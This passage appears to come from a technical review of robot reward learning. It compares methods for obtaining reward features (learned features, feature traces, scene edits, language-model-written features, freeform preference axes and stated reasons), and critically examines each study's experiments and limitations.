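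One driver's learned feature shows how the hand-designed heading feature was wrong. The hand-designed feature is a sine curve, which penalises a car for facing sideways and penalises it more for facing backwards. The learned feature peaked sharply at driving straight ahead and fell quickly to its minimum on either side, so facing sideways already scored about as low as possible.

Katz and colleagues generated the test pairs by picking random weights for the hand-designed features and finding the best trajectory for each set of weights. As in Basu and colleagues' user study, the options would therefore differ only by accident on anything those features don't measure, such as smooth braking. The training questions had the same limitation. The accuracy gains show that a learned feature improves predictions of choices between such trajectories, but they may be weak evidence about choices between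 other kinds of driving.

The network also had only four inputs: the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed, and its distance from the other car. It could reshape and combine these measurements, but it couldn't respond to anything else. Distance is the same in front and behind, so the network scored being ahead of the other car and being behind it equally. Adding an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking revealed that one driver preferred to be ahead, though it did not have the same effect for every driver. Similarly, a network that received only speed and height would never learn to avoid a laptop.

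With the four original features alone, the best trajectories for almost all the drivers were nearly identical. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied, which suggests that the original features were too coarse to capture people's differences. But nobody asked the drivers whether they liked the new trajectories better. For user 3, training failed and produced the only unsafe trajectory, even though the original features had predicted this driver's choices best. An engineer would need to check for each person whether the learned feature has made the driving worse.

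### When the weight depends on the situation

A feature with a good formula can still matter more in some situations than in others. For example, a kitchen robot can go straight past a stove or take a detour that adds 0.5 to its distance from the stove but loses 0.3 for being slower. When the stove is hot, the person's weight on distance is 0.8, so the extra distance is worth 0.40 and the robot should take the detour. When the stove is off, distance doesn't matter and the robot should go straight. If the robot learns a single weight of 0.4 from answers in both situations, it will value the extra distance at only 0.20 and go straight past the stove even when it is hot.

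*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) deals with this by changing the feature instead of the weight. For each hand-designed feature, a small neural network takes the feature's original value and the robot's other information about the current state, and produces a "calibrated" value. When the stove is off, the calibrated distance should be the same everywhere, so the weight of 0.8 has no effect. When the stove is hot, the calibrated value should rise with distance. The robot then learns ordinary weights on the calibrated features, and can reuse those features in other tasks.

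To train the network, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one a named feature is "better respected". If an empty cup and a full cup are equally close to a laptop, the person might choose the state with the empty cup. The person can also say that the states are equal, as with two positions near a cold stove. Answers of "equal" are especially useful because the robot learns from them when a feature doesn't matter, and the training gives them ten times the weight of other answers.

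Peng and colleagues collected per-feature preferences by asking people which value of a feature they liked better. The contextual question is how much that value matters in the circumstances. The robot doesn't need to be told in advance which circumstances are relevant, but its description of the state has to include them. If the robot can't tell from that description whether the cup is full, it can't learn that fullness matters.

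Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, in which an arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. They compared it with a method that learns a shared representation, including the effects of context, from preferences across many tasks. For this first stage, each method had 100 questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The researchers then counted how many ordinary comparisons each method needed to learn a new reward.

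Calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many comparisons, and were up to 15 per cent better after five to ten comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features. The simulations also suited the method, because the simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. When context affected only one feature, the researchers specified which one for the method.

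They also invited 12 people to teach their own preferences about how far a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature, then rated four unlabelled versions of it: the original, and calibrated versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. Participants rated every calibrated version significantly higher than the original. They also rated the version trained on 50 answers significantly higher than the one trained on 25, but ratings levelled off after that. This suggests that a person needs to answer about 50 questions per feature, or 100 for two features, before the robot learns any weights.

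People disagreed about what context should change. For distance to a person, six participants had similar preferences, while the other six were split among five variations. For distance to the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. An engineer who calibrated the features once for everybody would have got them wrong for almost half of these people.

Participants judged the features on a screen, with only a few distinct levels of heat and sharpness, so the study doesn't show whether they would have liked how a robot using those features moved. The simulated results were messier when the levels were continuous. The networks did not always learn that distance to a stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, and for a full cup, the calibrated laptop distance was low almost everywhere, even where the cup was a safe distance away. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame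 the random choice of questions, which left out important situations.

### When the features don't add up

The robot can't change the stove's heat. A harder case arises when the robot controls both of the features that interact. Someone may want the coffee to move fast when it is far from the laptop and slowly when it is near. A sum of separate features can't represent this preference, because fast movement would have to score higher than slow movement far from the laptop and lower near it. Changing the weights or the shape of either feature won't help, because speed and distance each add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the other. A robot that learns from answers about both situations may conclude that the person doesn't care about speed, when they have a strong preference about it in each.

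It is hard to say how often this happens. Most of Morris and colleagues' participants did not add up all the attributes, but many of them relied on a single attribute. A weighted sum can represent that by setting the other weights to zero.

Katz and colleagues' network can represent an interaction between speed and distance because it takes both as inputs. A calibrated speed feature could do the same if the robot's description of the state included the distance. Either way, the robot needs many more answers to learn the interaction than to learn a single weight. An engineer who writes a combined feature by hand has to know which features interact. Seven driving features form 21 possible pairs, and each pair that matters needs a formula, a weight and a name that passengers will understand.

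## Can users or language models supply the features instead?

Users and language models can supply some of the features that an engineer would otherwise write. A person can teach a missing feature by guiding the robot's arm or rearranging the objects around it. The robot can also learn features from the behaviours people choose to try out, or a language model can write the formulas that define them. All of these methods still depend on something an engineer prepared, and some produce features that nobody can name.

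### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

A robot that notices a low β knows only that its features explain a push badly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gave it a next step, which is to ask the person to teach the missing feature. Their method, FERL, predates the use of language models for this job, and newer methods still build on it. It works like this:

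1. Someone pushes the arm. If the robot's estimate of β falls below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), it pauses.
2. The person gives several feature traces. A feature trace is a guided movement from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For closeness to a laptop, the person holds the cup above the keyboard and moves it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and at other heights.
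3. The robot trains a small neural network whose output falls along every trace.
4. It adds the network to its feature list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and updates the weights.

The person doesn't have to score any state. Each state in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 31 states, about the average length, gives 465 ordered pairs. The network learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, with its outputs for two states replacing the rewards of two trajectories. For example, a half-trained network might output 0.6 for a state directly above the laptop and 0.7 for a later state ten centimetres to the side. With β at 1, the formula gives the first state only a 0.475 chance of scoring higher, so training raises the first output relative to the second. A second part of the loss pulls the outputs at the start of all traces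 towards one shared value and those at the end towards another. Without it, the feature could fall along every trace but start from a different level each time.

The order of the states doesn't determine the feature's shape between them. A linear clearance feature and a curved one both change in the same direction all along the path, so they fit exactly the same pairs.

The last step uses the update rule for pushes. If the push lowered closeness to the laptop from 0.9 to 0.3 and α is 1, the new weight is −0.6, and the robot replans its path further from the laptop. The traces alone couldn't have provided that weight, or even its sign. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore treats traces as supplementary feedback, useful only in combination with another kind.

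This works only if the robot notices the problem. In the first room of the two-room example, height explained the person's choices very well, so a robot there would have no reason to ask for traces.

### How good were the taught features?

Someone who knew the algorithm taught six features to a real robot arm, recording 20 traces for each, or 40 for the two hardest. The researchers compared the learned features with the intended formulas at 10,000 arm positions. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and closeness to the laptop. The most complex feature, which penalised being above either of two objects or passing between them, had roughly the right shape after ten traces but lacked detail.

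The baseline was deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural-network reward directly on demonstrations. In each of three tasks, both methods had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the baseline had more recorded states to learn from. FERL's reward also produced better movements (p = 0.0001).

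In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) later started with an empty list of features. An expert taught one, two or three features with up to ten traces each, then gave one to three demonstrations to set the weights. The baseline received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. FERL produced better movements than the baseline when the reward combined two or three features, but not when it consisted of one simple feature.

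Results with ordinary users were more mixed. Because of the pandemic, the study used a simulated arm, which 12 people dragged with a mouse to teach three features after ten minutes of practice. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. When only one feature was missing, the users' version led to a better reward than the baseline, even though the baseline had expert demonstrations from the real arm. When all three features came from users, there was no reliable advantage. Perhaps the errors in the three features added up, but a mouse is also a poor tool for showing distances in three dimensions, as some participants complained.

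All 12 participants had a technical background, and they saw a picture of each feature before teaching it. The study shows that such people can reproduce a feature somebody has explained to them, but not whether they could work out what bothered them about a movement and then teach it. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

With FERL, the user defines the feature, but an engineer still has to choose the network's inputs. A full description of the arm and objects had 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network learned accidental patterns in them. The researchers cut the list to 36 and, in the main experiments, trained each feature on either positions or orientations, whichever suited it. An automatic method for choosing between them was right about 85 per cent of the time, and its wrong choices made the feature worse.

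Users can name a feature they have taught, but they can't read it as a formula. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the feature's values and letting them reject the feature. Their participants saw such pictures after teaching the robot and tended to become more confident in their teaching, but nobody tested whether they would have spotted a bad feature.

### Moving the laptop instead

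When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they also drag it away from the cup next to the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person instead moves the laptop while the robot's motion stays fixed. Nothing else changes, so the laptop must be the reason for the edit. People make these edits with virtual objects in an extended-reality headset, where they can also swap a full cup for an empty one and a bad starting position can't damage anything.

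Their method, FERRET, learns from both kinds of trace. The researchers tried two designs. A relational model receives each object's type, its attributes, such as open, fragile or hot, and its position relative to the robot's hand. Graph models receive a network of objects and must learn which relations are important.

| What the robot should learn | Traces that move the arm | Traces that move the laptop |
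|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | FERL and all the new models learned it | Only the relational model learned it accurately |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model could separate the two objects | The relational model came close to the right feature |
| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | FERL couldn't represent this; the graph models almost ignored the laptop when the cup was closed | Not tested |

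The relational model has an advantage because moving the laptop ten centimetres to the left changes its inputs in the same way as moving the hand ten centimetres to the right. FERL's network takes separate coordinates for the hand and the laptop, and probably can't learn from a few traces that these two moves are equivalent. The graph models penalised too wide an area when they learned from scene edits.

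The second row of the table is the best evidence for scene edits, because more arm traces of the same kind would not have helped. But Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves, so it isn't known whether ordinary people would make edits this informative. They also say the method is useful for preferences about where objects are relative to each other, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop wherever the robot is, but none of the three tests involved a preference about two objects standing on the table.

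An engineer still has to list the object types and attributes and, for the more accurate model, choose the relations. Like FERL, the method produces a network that the teacher can name and inspect as a map of high and low values. It doesn't yet learn how much weight to give a preference, but the researchers suggest that a person could show this by moving the object only until the robot's path becomes acceptable.

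### Learning from what people try out

Feature traces take deliberate effort, and people don't benefit from them until the robot has learned. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, looked for information in what people were already doing. They had 25 participants design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. For each of four messages, such as "I'm searching", participants chose a video, a sound and a head movement from a library of more than 8,000 options.

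Up to a hundred options appeared on the screen at once. Participants tried some on the robot and ignored the rest. The researchers assumed that the options a person tried had something in common that the ignored ones lacked. They trained a network to turn each behaviour into a list of numbers, using groups of three: two behaviours that the person had tried and one they had ignored, or the reverse. The loss for each group is:

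max(d(same) − d(different) + α, 0)

Here d(same) is the squared distance between the numbers for two behaviours from the same set, d(different) is the squared distance between one of them and the odd one out, and α is a margin. If d(same) is 2, d(different) is 2.5 and α is 1, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero if d(different) rises to 3. Any single choice is weak evidence, since people also tried things out of curiosity, but the network learns from everybody's choices together.

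The data were quick to collect. Each person tried about 73 options at 9 seconds each, while picking a favourite from three took 27 seconds per question.

The researchers tested the features by having 42 new people rank behaviours and measuring how quickly a linear reward on each set of features matched their preferences. They compared seven ways of producing features across three kinds of signal and five list lengths, giving 15 comparisons. A method that used the exploration data came first in 13 of them, but exploration data alone came first only once. The usual winner combined it with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct behaviours without human input. Adding the exploration data to that network improved the result in 11 of the 15 comparisons, which is a fairer measure of what the data contributed.

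Another test used a neural-network reward to predict people's rankings. For head movements, features from an untrained random network did as well as the best learned features.

With this method, users supply the features without being asked to, and later users benefit. The designer still needs a large library of behaviours that all complete the task, and a way to summarise each one so that people can skim them. The features are lists of 8 to 128 numbers with no names, which the researchers propose to explain by showing a similar behaviour that an earlier user designed. *Asking Smarter Questions* allows for learned features in its reward, but the robot can't ask someone to focus on the 17th number in a list, or include that number in a question about which feature mattered most.

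### Getting a language model to find the difference

Merker and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant features from a hand-written list of eight. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the list itself. Their method, ALGAE, alternates between proposing a feature and fitting the weights.

Suppose the robot's feature list contains only distance to the goal. The robot plans its best trajectory, which goes straight over the laptop, while the person's demonstration curves around the laptop. The language model receives both trajectories, a description of the task and the scene, and the names of the features already on the list. It must name one new feature that explains the difference and write code to calculate it. The robot adds "distance to the laptop" to its list, refits all the weights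 to the demonstration, and plans again. If the new trajectory is still too different, the process repeats.

The robot's trajectory is useful because it shows which features are missing from the current list. A language model given only the task has to predict every feature that might matter. In the experiments, such a model tended to include many irrelevant features, all of which needed weights.

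The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The table shows how well the robot did when the relevant object had moved since the demonstration, on a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features proposed at once | Language model also sets the weights | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
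| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Peng and colleagues report that ALGAE outperformed the alternatives on every feature, but for distance to the person it only tied with the language model that set its own weights. Each result is an average of only three runs. The one clear success was on the laptop feature, perhaps because a detour around an object is easy to recognise in a list of coordinates.

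They also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations for each of three chores. To water a plant, for example, Spot had to hold the can at the right height above the pot. ALGAE's lead was larger here than in simulation. In a cluttered room, the language model working without the comparison included the robot's position relative to every known object.

The abstract describes ALGAE as finding missing features "without any human input", but in the simulations, the program decided when to stop by comparing the two trajectories on the true features after each round. A real robot wouldn't know those features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a person could watch the robot and decide when to stop instead.

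Apart from that, the person only gives demonstrations. The engineer supplies the object positions, an explanation of what the numbers in the trajectory mean, and the instructions to the language model. The result is much easier to check than a neural network, because each feature has a name and a short piece of code. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have language models write the entire reward function as code from expert trajectories. Behaviour can also be judged against a description in ordinary language, without a feature list.

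### Editing the list in plain words

A list that only grows will eventually contain features that no longer help. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method named FLEX, which also removes features and makes narrow ones more general. The person watches the robot and types a correction. A language model decides which edits it calls for and writes any new code, and the robot then fits the weights to demonstrations. The following example comes from the paper:

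| What is on the table | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl, which the person wrongly thinks matters | "Go near the bowl." | Add a feature for the bowl |
| The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add a feature for the laptop |
| The bowl, now overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Remove the bowl feature |
| A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
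| The phone without the laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Widen the laptop feature to all electronics |

In the fourth scene, the robot avoids the phone only because it is avoiding the laptop. A person could find the gap in the robot's list by reading the list, but not by watching the robot move.

The researchers tested FLEX in a grid world, where the robot had to avoid things such as hot appliances. They used the same scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o again:

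| Edits needed | FLEX | One open request for a new list | Only adding features | Only removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Methods that can make only one kind of edit were bound to do poorly on the other kinds. The open request is a better comparison because it could have produced any list, and it still did worse in every row. Dividing the job into separate questions evidently helped GPT-4o, though a newer model might benefit less.

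In a separate test with 105 trials per operation, individual edits still went wrong 8.6 per cent of the time for adding, 5.7 per cent for generalising and 3.8 per cent for removing. If such errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. Some of those edits would be harmless, and the person could correct others later if they noticed them.

Twelve people then gave five corrections to each of three methods while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and not changing other things by mistake (p = 0.047). They didn't rate FLEX as significantly easier to use. The researchers also combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

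The user no longer has to move anything to specify a feature, although someone still has to provide demonstrations for the weights. The engineer now has to label objects, because FLEX can extend a laptop feature to a phone only if someone has tagged both as "electronic". The instructions also contain two examples of feature code, one for distance to a book and one for the angle of a coffee cup.

The distance example includes some hand-designed choices, such as counting closeness only within 40 centimetres. If the language model copies that limit, no weight will make the robot keep 60 centimetres away. Typing "stay even further away from the laptop" won't help, because FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter, not how much each one matters.

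The example also averages over all matching objects. With one device on the table, a cup held directly above it gets a closeness value of 0.4 at each moment. With five devices well apart, a cup held directly above one of them gets only 0.08. A robot with a fixed weight on this feature would therefore be less careful around each device as more were added. A user who reads the name "distance to electronics" would have no reason to suspect this, so somebody has to check the code too.

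Words can also leave it unclear how far to generalise. In the grid tests, the correction "Don't burn yourself on the stove" was meant to produce a feature about the stove in some scenarios and about all heat sources in others. A person who says "don't spill on my laptop" may not care about spills on an old calculator. The robot could settle this with a relevance question, such as "Should I keep away from the calculator too?"

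The user study couldn't show how often the language model guesses wrongly about such things, because the researchers assigned participants preferences that most people would share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Both language-model papers acknowledge that their methods depend on common sense and may fail when someone wants something unusual. If a person steers the cup around an apple because they can't stand its smell, a language model may well guess that they are avoiding the nearby laptop. The person could instead use feature traces to teach the robot about the apple, which wouldn't depend on a language model's guess.

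## Can people judge robots by criteria they name themselves?

Some of the things people care about in a robot's behaviour are hard to turn into a formula. Suppose a robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. Someone watching may want it to use the spatula, because gripper fingers on food are unhygienic, and to place the toast neatly. An engineer could write a feature for speed in a minute, but features for "hygiene" and "quality of plating" would take much longer.

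In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), a method from June 2026, people judge robots by criteria they name themselves. An annotator watches two recordings side by side, types in the criteria that seem relevant, and says which robot did better on each, or that they were equal. Each criterion is called a preference axis. A neural network learns from these answers how to score a recording on a named axis, so nobody writes code to measure it.

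### Learning a score for each axis

The reward model is a vision-language model, a network that already knows a good deal about images and text. It receives images from the robot's two cameras and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" It gives a score at each moment, and these add up to r(τ, l), the score of trajectory τ on axis l. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(the annotator's choice on axis l)

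Here P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with β at 1 and the two scores on that axis in place of rewards. The sum runs over every pair and every axis that the annotator judged. Suppose A is quick but grabs the toast with its fingers, while B is slower but uses the spatula. A half-trained model might score them like this:

| Axis | Score of A | Score of B | Annotator's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
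|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.2 | 0.4 | A | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Hygiene | −0.5 | −0.7 | B | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The model has hygiene backwards, so training will mostly correct that. If the annotator could only say which trajectory was better overall, they would have to weigh speed against hygiene themselves, and the robot would receive only their overall choice.

The formula is the same as Peng and colleagues' per-feature loss, but the inputs differ. Their model scores the value of one feature, such as "green", which must be measured beforehand. FPL's network takes the whole recording as input and must learn to recognise hygiene from it, but a single network handles every axis, so it can learn from answers about "speed" and "fast" together.

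FPL also omits the overall choices and feature weights from Peng and colleagues' method, so it doesn't learn how much speed a person would give up for better hygiene.

### From scores to movement

Whoever operates the robot makes that trade-off. The reward model scores all the recorded trajectories on a chosen set of axes. The researchers then subtract the axis's average from each score and divide by the axis's standard deviation. For example, if hygiene scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a trajectory that scores 6 gets 1.5.

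They add these numbers to the robot's written instruction, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: 1.5". They then train a policy, the network that controls the robot, to imitate the recorded movements given that instruction. Bad recordings are useful too, because they are paired with low scores. After training, the operator puts high scores in the instruction. The new policy's attempts can be recorded and used in another round of comparisons.

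### Results on real robots

The researchers tested FPL on four tasks with a real robot arm, with about 20 attempts per method and task. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put a cube in a bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Also imitate successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
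| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall preferences, more answers | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| FPL | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

FPL's average is 38 points above the next best method's. Individual results are uncertain by up to about 11 points, but such a large average lead is very unlikely to be luck.

The fourth row answers an objection to Basu and colleagues' and Peng and colleagues' experiments, in which the richer questions also produced more answers. In the toast task, FPL learned from 295 pairs, on which annotators made more than 1,477 judgements. The researchers collected 1,492 overall preferences for the comparison, and the resulting robot succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts against FPL's 70. More answers of the ordinary kind evidently weren't enough. (For the shorts, an equal number would have cost too much, so they collected 1,336 overall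 preferences, which still took longer than FPL's labels.)

The cube task somewhat inflates FPL's average lead. FPL's instruction included a high target for the desired bowl, while the other methods seem not to have been given any information about which of the three bowls that was. They scored close to the one in three expected from choosing at random. Without this task, FPL's average lead is 33 points, which is still large.

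Annotators also reportedly produced labels 1.85 times as fast, because they watched each pair once and then answered several questions about it. At that rate, a pair with five judgements should take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. This speed-up doesn't measure effort, and Peng and colleagues' participants found judging every feature frustrating. FPL's "equal" option may help, since annotators don't have to invent a preference. But FPL discards those answers in training, whereas Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found such answers especially useful for learning when a feature doesn't matter.

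### Results in simulation

In one simulated task, the robot had to put bread and a can into the right boxes, in the right order, without dropping them. In the other, it had to put a nut on the right-hand peg, or on the left-hand one when the researchers reversed the goal. Throughput in the table rises with both success and speed:

| Method | Bread and can (success) | Right peg (throughput) | Left peg (throughput) |
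|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Also imitate successful attempts | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| FPL's rewards, averaged to weight the imitation | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Learn from success and time taken | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall preferences, same number of answers | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| FPL | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

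For the bread and can, FPL's lead over overall preferences with the same number of answers is only 0.05, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.06, so separate axes have no clear benefit. How the policy uses the scores mattered much more. Averaging FPL's own rewards and using them to set how strongly the policy imitates each recording gave a success rate of just 0.18.

The peg results are better evidence for separate axes. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL still learned to combine "fast" from one set of demonstrations with "right peg" from another. It placed the nut on the right peg in 253 time steps on average, compared with 392 for overall preferences with equal answers.

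The researchers write that only FPL performed well on both pegs. But their detailed results show that the policy trained on an equal number of overall preferences also did, succeeding in 95 per cent of attempts on the right peg and 96 per cent on the left, although it was slower.

### How freely did people choose their criteria?

Annotators clearly invented their own axes in only one of the four real tasks, plating toast. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for setting the table and the cube. They describe the shorts task as predefined in one place and freeform in another. Most of the 38-point gain therefore supports judging several named criteria separately, and only the toast result clearly tests letting people name the criteria themselves.

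Even there, people free to name their own criteria judged nearly every pair on the same few. They used 41 different labels, but many were synonyms, and the labels fall into six topics. Across 295 pairs, plating quality came up 288 times, hygiene 284 times and speed 283 times. An engineer could probably have listed these criteria after watching people label a dozen pairs.

Letting annotators choose their own criteria may be more useful when a robot improves. In early rounds of folding shorts, annotators mostly judged whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, they paid more attention to wrinkles and to the alignment of the finished garment. A list of criteria written at the start might have left out wrinkles, because there were no folded shorts to look at yet.

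### What was FPL not compared with?

The experiments show that several judgements can be better than one, but they don't show that named axes are better than formulas, because none of the other methods used hand-designed features. The peg task would have been an easy place to check. Its two axes, speed and choice of peg, can both be measured exactly in a simulator, so a few lines of code could have replaced the annotators' judgements on 100 pairs.

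Plating toast is a fairer example of what FPL is for, because a formula for neatness would be hard to write. But a language model might still write usable reward code from people's remarks. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava et al., 2026) takes this approach and reports 86 per cent satisfaction across 116 preferences. FPL wasn't tested against that approach either.

Another advantage of a formula is that an engineer can check what it measures. FPL's reward model receives images of only 128 by 128 pixels and, for the toast, only every twentieth frame. If a finger briefly touches the bread between two of those frames, the hygiene score can't reflect it, though a contact sensor would detect it.

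The model may also learn the wrong cue from the frames it does get. If the robot is always slow when it uses the spatula, slowness predicts the hygiene answers as well as the spatula does. The separate answers about speed don't prevent this, because they train only the speed score.

The success of the finished robots doesn't rule out such errors, because a policy's performance also depends on the learning algorithm and the control system, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They tested 27 reward models and similar evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were good at ranking whole attempts, but their moment-by-moment scores followed the progress of the movement more closely than the state of the task. None signalled when the decisive camera view was missing. For hygiene, the decisive view could be that of the fingers.

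### Someone still has to choose the axes and the targets

FPL's policy accepts only the axes it was trained with. For the toast task, the researchers reduced the 41 labels to five: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating. A user who later cares about crumbs on the table can type the word and the reward model will return some score, but the policy must be retrained before it can use that score. The researchers list the fixed axes as a limitation, along with the need to select target scores when the robot runs.

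Those targets have the same problem as importance ratings, because their meaning also depends on the range. "Hygiene: 2" means behaviour two standard deviations above the average recording. If the robot touched the toast with its fingers in every recording, even the highest score describes unhygienic behaviour. If the recordings improve from round to round, the same number will stand for better behaviour each time.

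Some combinations of targets may also be impossible. An operator can request the fastest and the most careful movement at once, but the policy's training data may contain nothing close to both, and the targets don't specify which matters more. A linear reward learned from overall comparisons would have captured that trade-off. With FPL, the operator has to find acceptable targets by trial and error, much as Ratner and colleagues' participants did with sliders.

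Changing a target doesn't require retraining, so two people can get different behaviour from the same robot. But both people have to use each word in the same sense as the robot. Participants in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study disagreed about what counts as a safe distance from a stove, and people may disagree as much about "careful".

### Using a reason as a direction

A person can make one overall choice and say why, instead of judging every axis. The robot has to connect words with movements to use the explanation. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a network to do this for remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The network turns each trajectory and each remark into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that adding a remark's embedding to a trajectory's gives roughly the embedding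 of the improved trajectory.

The robot then learns that the person prefers this imaginary trajectory to the one they saw. It also infers that they prefer it to the trajectories other remarks would have produced, since they could have asked for those changes instead. In a study with a real robot, people rated the results 23.9 per cent higher than those of ordinary comparisons, and teaching was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. The method doesn't need feature formulas to learn a reward, but in the simulations, the remarks in its training data came from hand-designed features.

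ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, uses the person's stated reason to decide which part of a trajectory's embedding may explain their choice. It was tested with the red and blue cubes, where the robot had to learn that size mattered and colour didn't.

Call the trajectory's embedding φ, the task description's θ and the reason's ψ. The reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

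φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let ψ be (1, 0) and θ be (0.6, 0.8). The person prefers the first trajectory "because the cube is larger":

| Trajectory | φ | Reward along the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the larger cube | (2, 1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Picks up the smaller cube | (1, 3) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

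The total is wrong because the remainder, which might represent colour, is higher for the smaller cube. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the rewards along the reason, which pushes 1.2 and 0.6 further apart. The strict version of ReCouPLe also penalises the squared difference between the remainders, here (0.8 − 2.4)² = 2.56, which pulls them together. A third term limits how much of the reward can lie along the reason, so that the network doesn't put all of it there.

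Removing the penalty on the remainders lowered average accuracy after the colours were swapped from 87 to 73 per cent. Removing the limit as well made almost no further difference.

These formulas don't specify that the direction (1, 0) means size, so the network could use it for redness instead. Training on several tasks with the same reason prevents this. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so size explains the choices in both tasks, while redness would explain them in the picking task but contradict them in the placing task. If a robot had learned only from the picking task, "the cube is larger" would have fitted redness equally well. The experiments always trained ReCouPLe on at least two tasks, so they don't show that a reason helps when an irrelevant feature always accompanies the one the reason names.

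### How much did the reasons help?

The researchers report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy under changed conditions. This matches the strict version's result for picking with swapped colours, but only against a reward trained on picking alone, which was right 54 per cent of the time. Against plain comparisons from the same two tasks, the strict version was about 1.4 times as accurate.

With four training tasks, the strict version's lead in picking shrank to 77 per cent against 71, and in pulling it did worse than plain comparisons (86 against 91). These robots received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers. When they had to learn from camera images instead, the reasons helped far more:

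| Four training tasks, colours swapped | Plain comparisons | ReCouPLe (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, from numbers | 71% | 77% |
| Pulling, from numbers | 91% | 86% |
| Picking, from images | 53% | 96% |
| Pulling, from images | 59% | 98% |

The method also worked when the wording varied. When the researchers replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", picking accuracy rose from 82 to 87 per cent in the two-task experiment.

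To test whether reasons carry over to a new task, the researchers trained the reward on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested it on lifting the puck with no wall. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards performed up to twice as well as the alternatives. The reward was still poor, ranking 66 per cent of the new pairs correctly, compared with 55 per cent for plain comparisons and 50 per cent for guessing.

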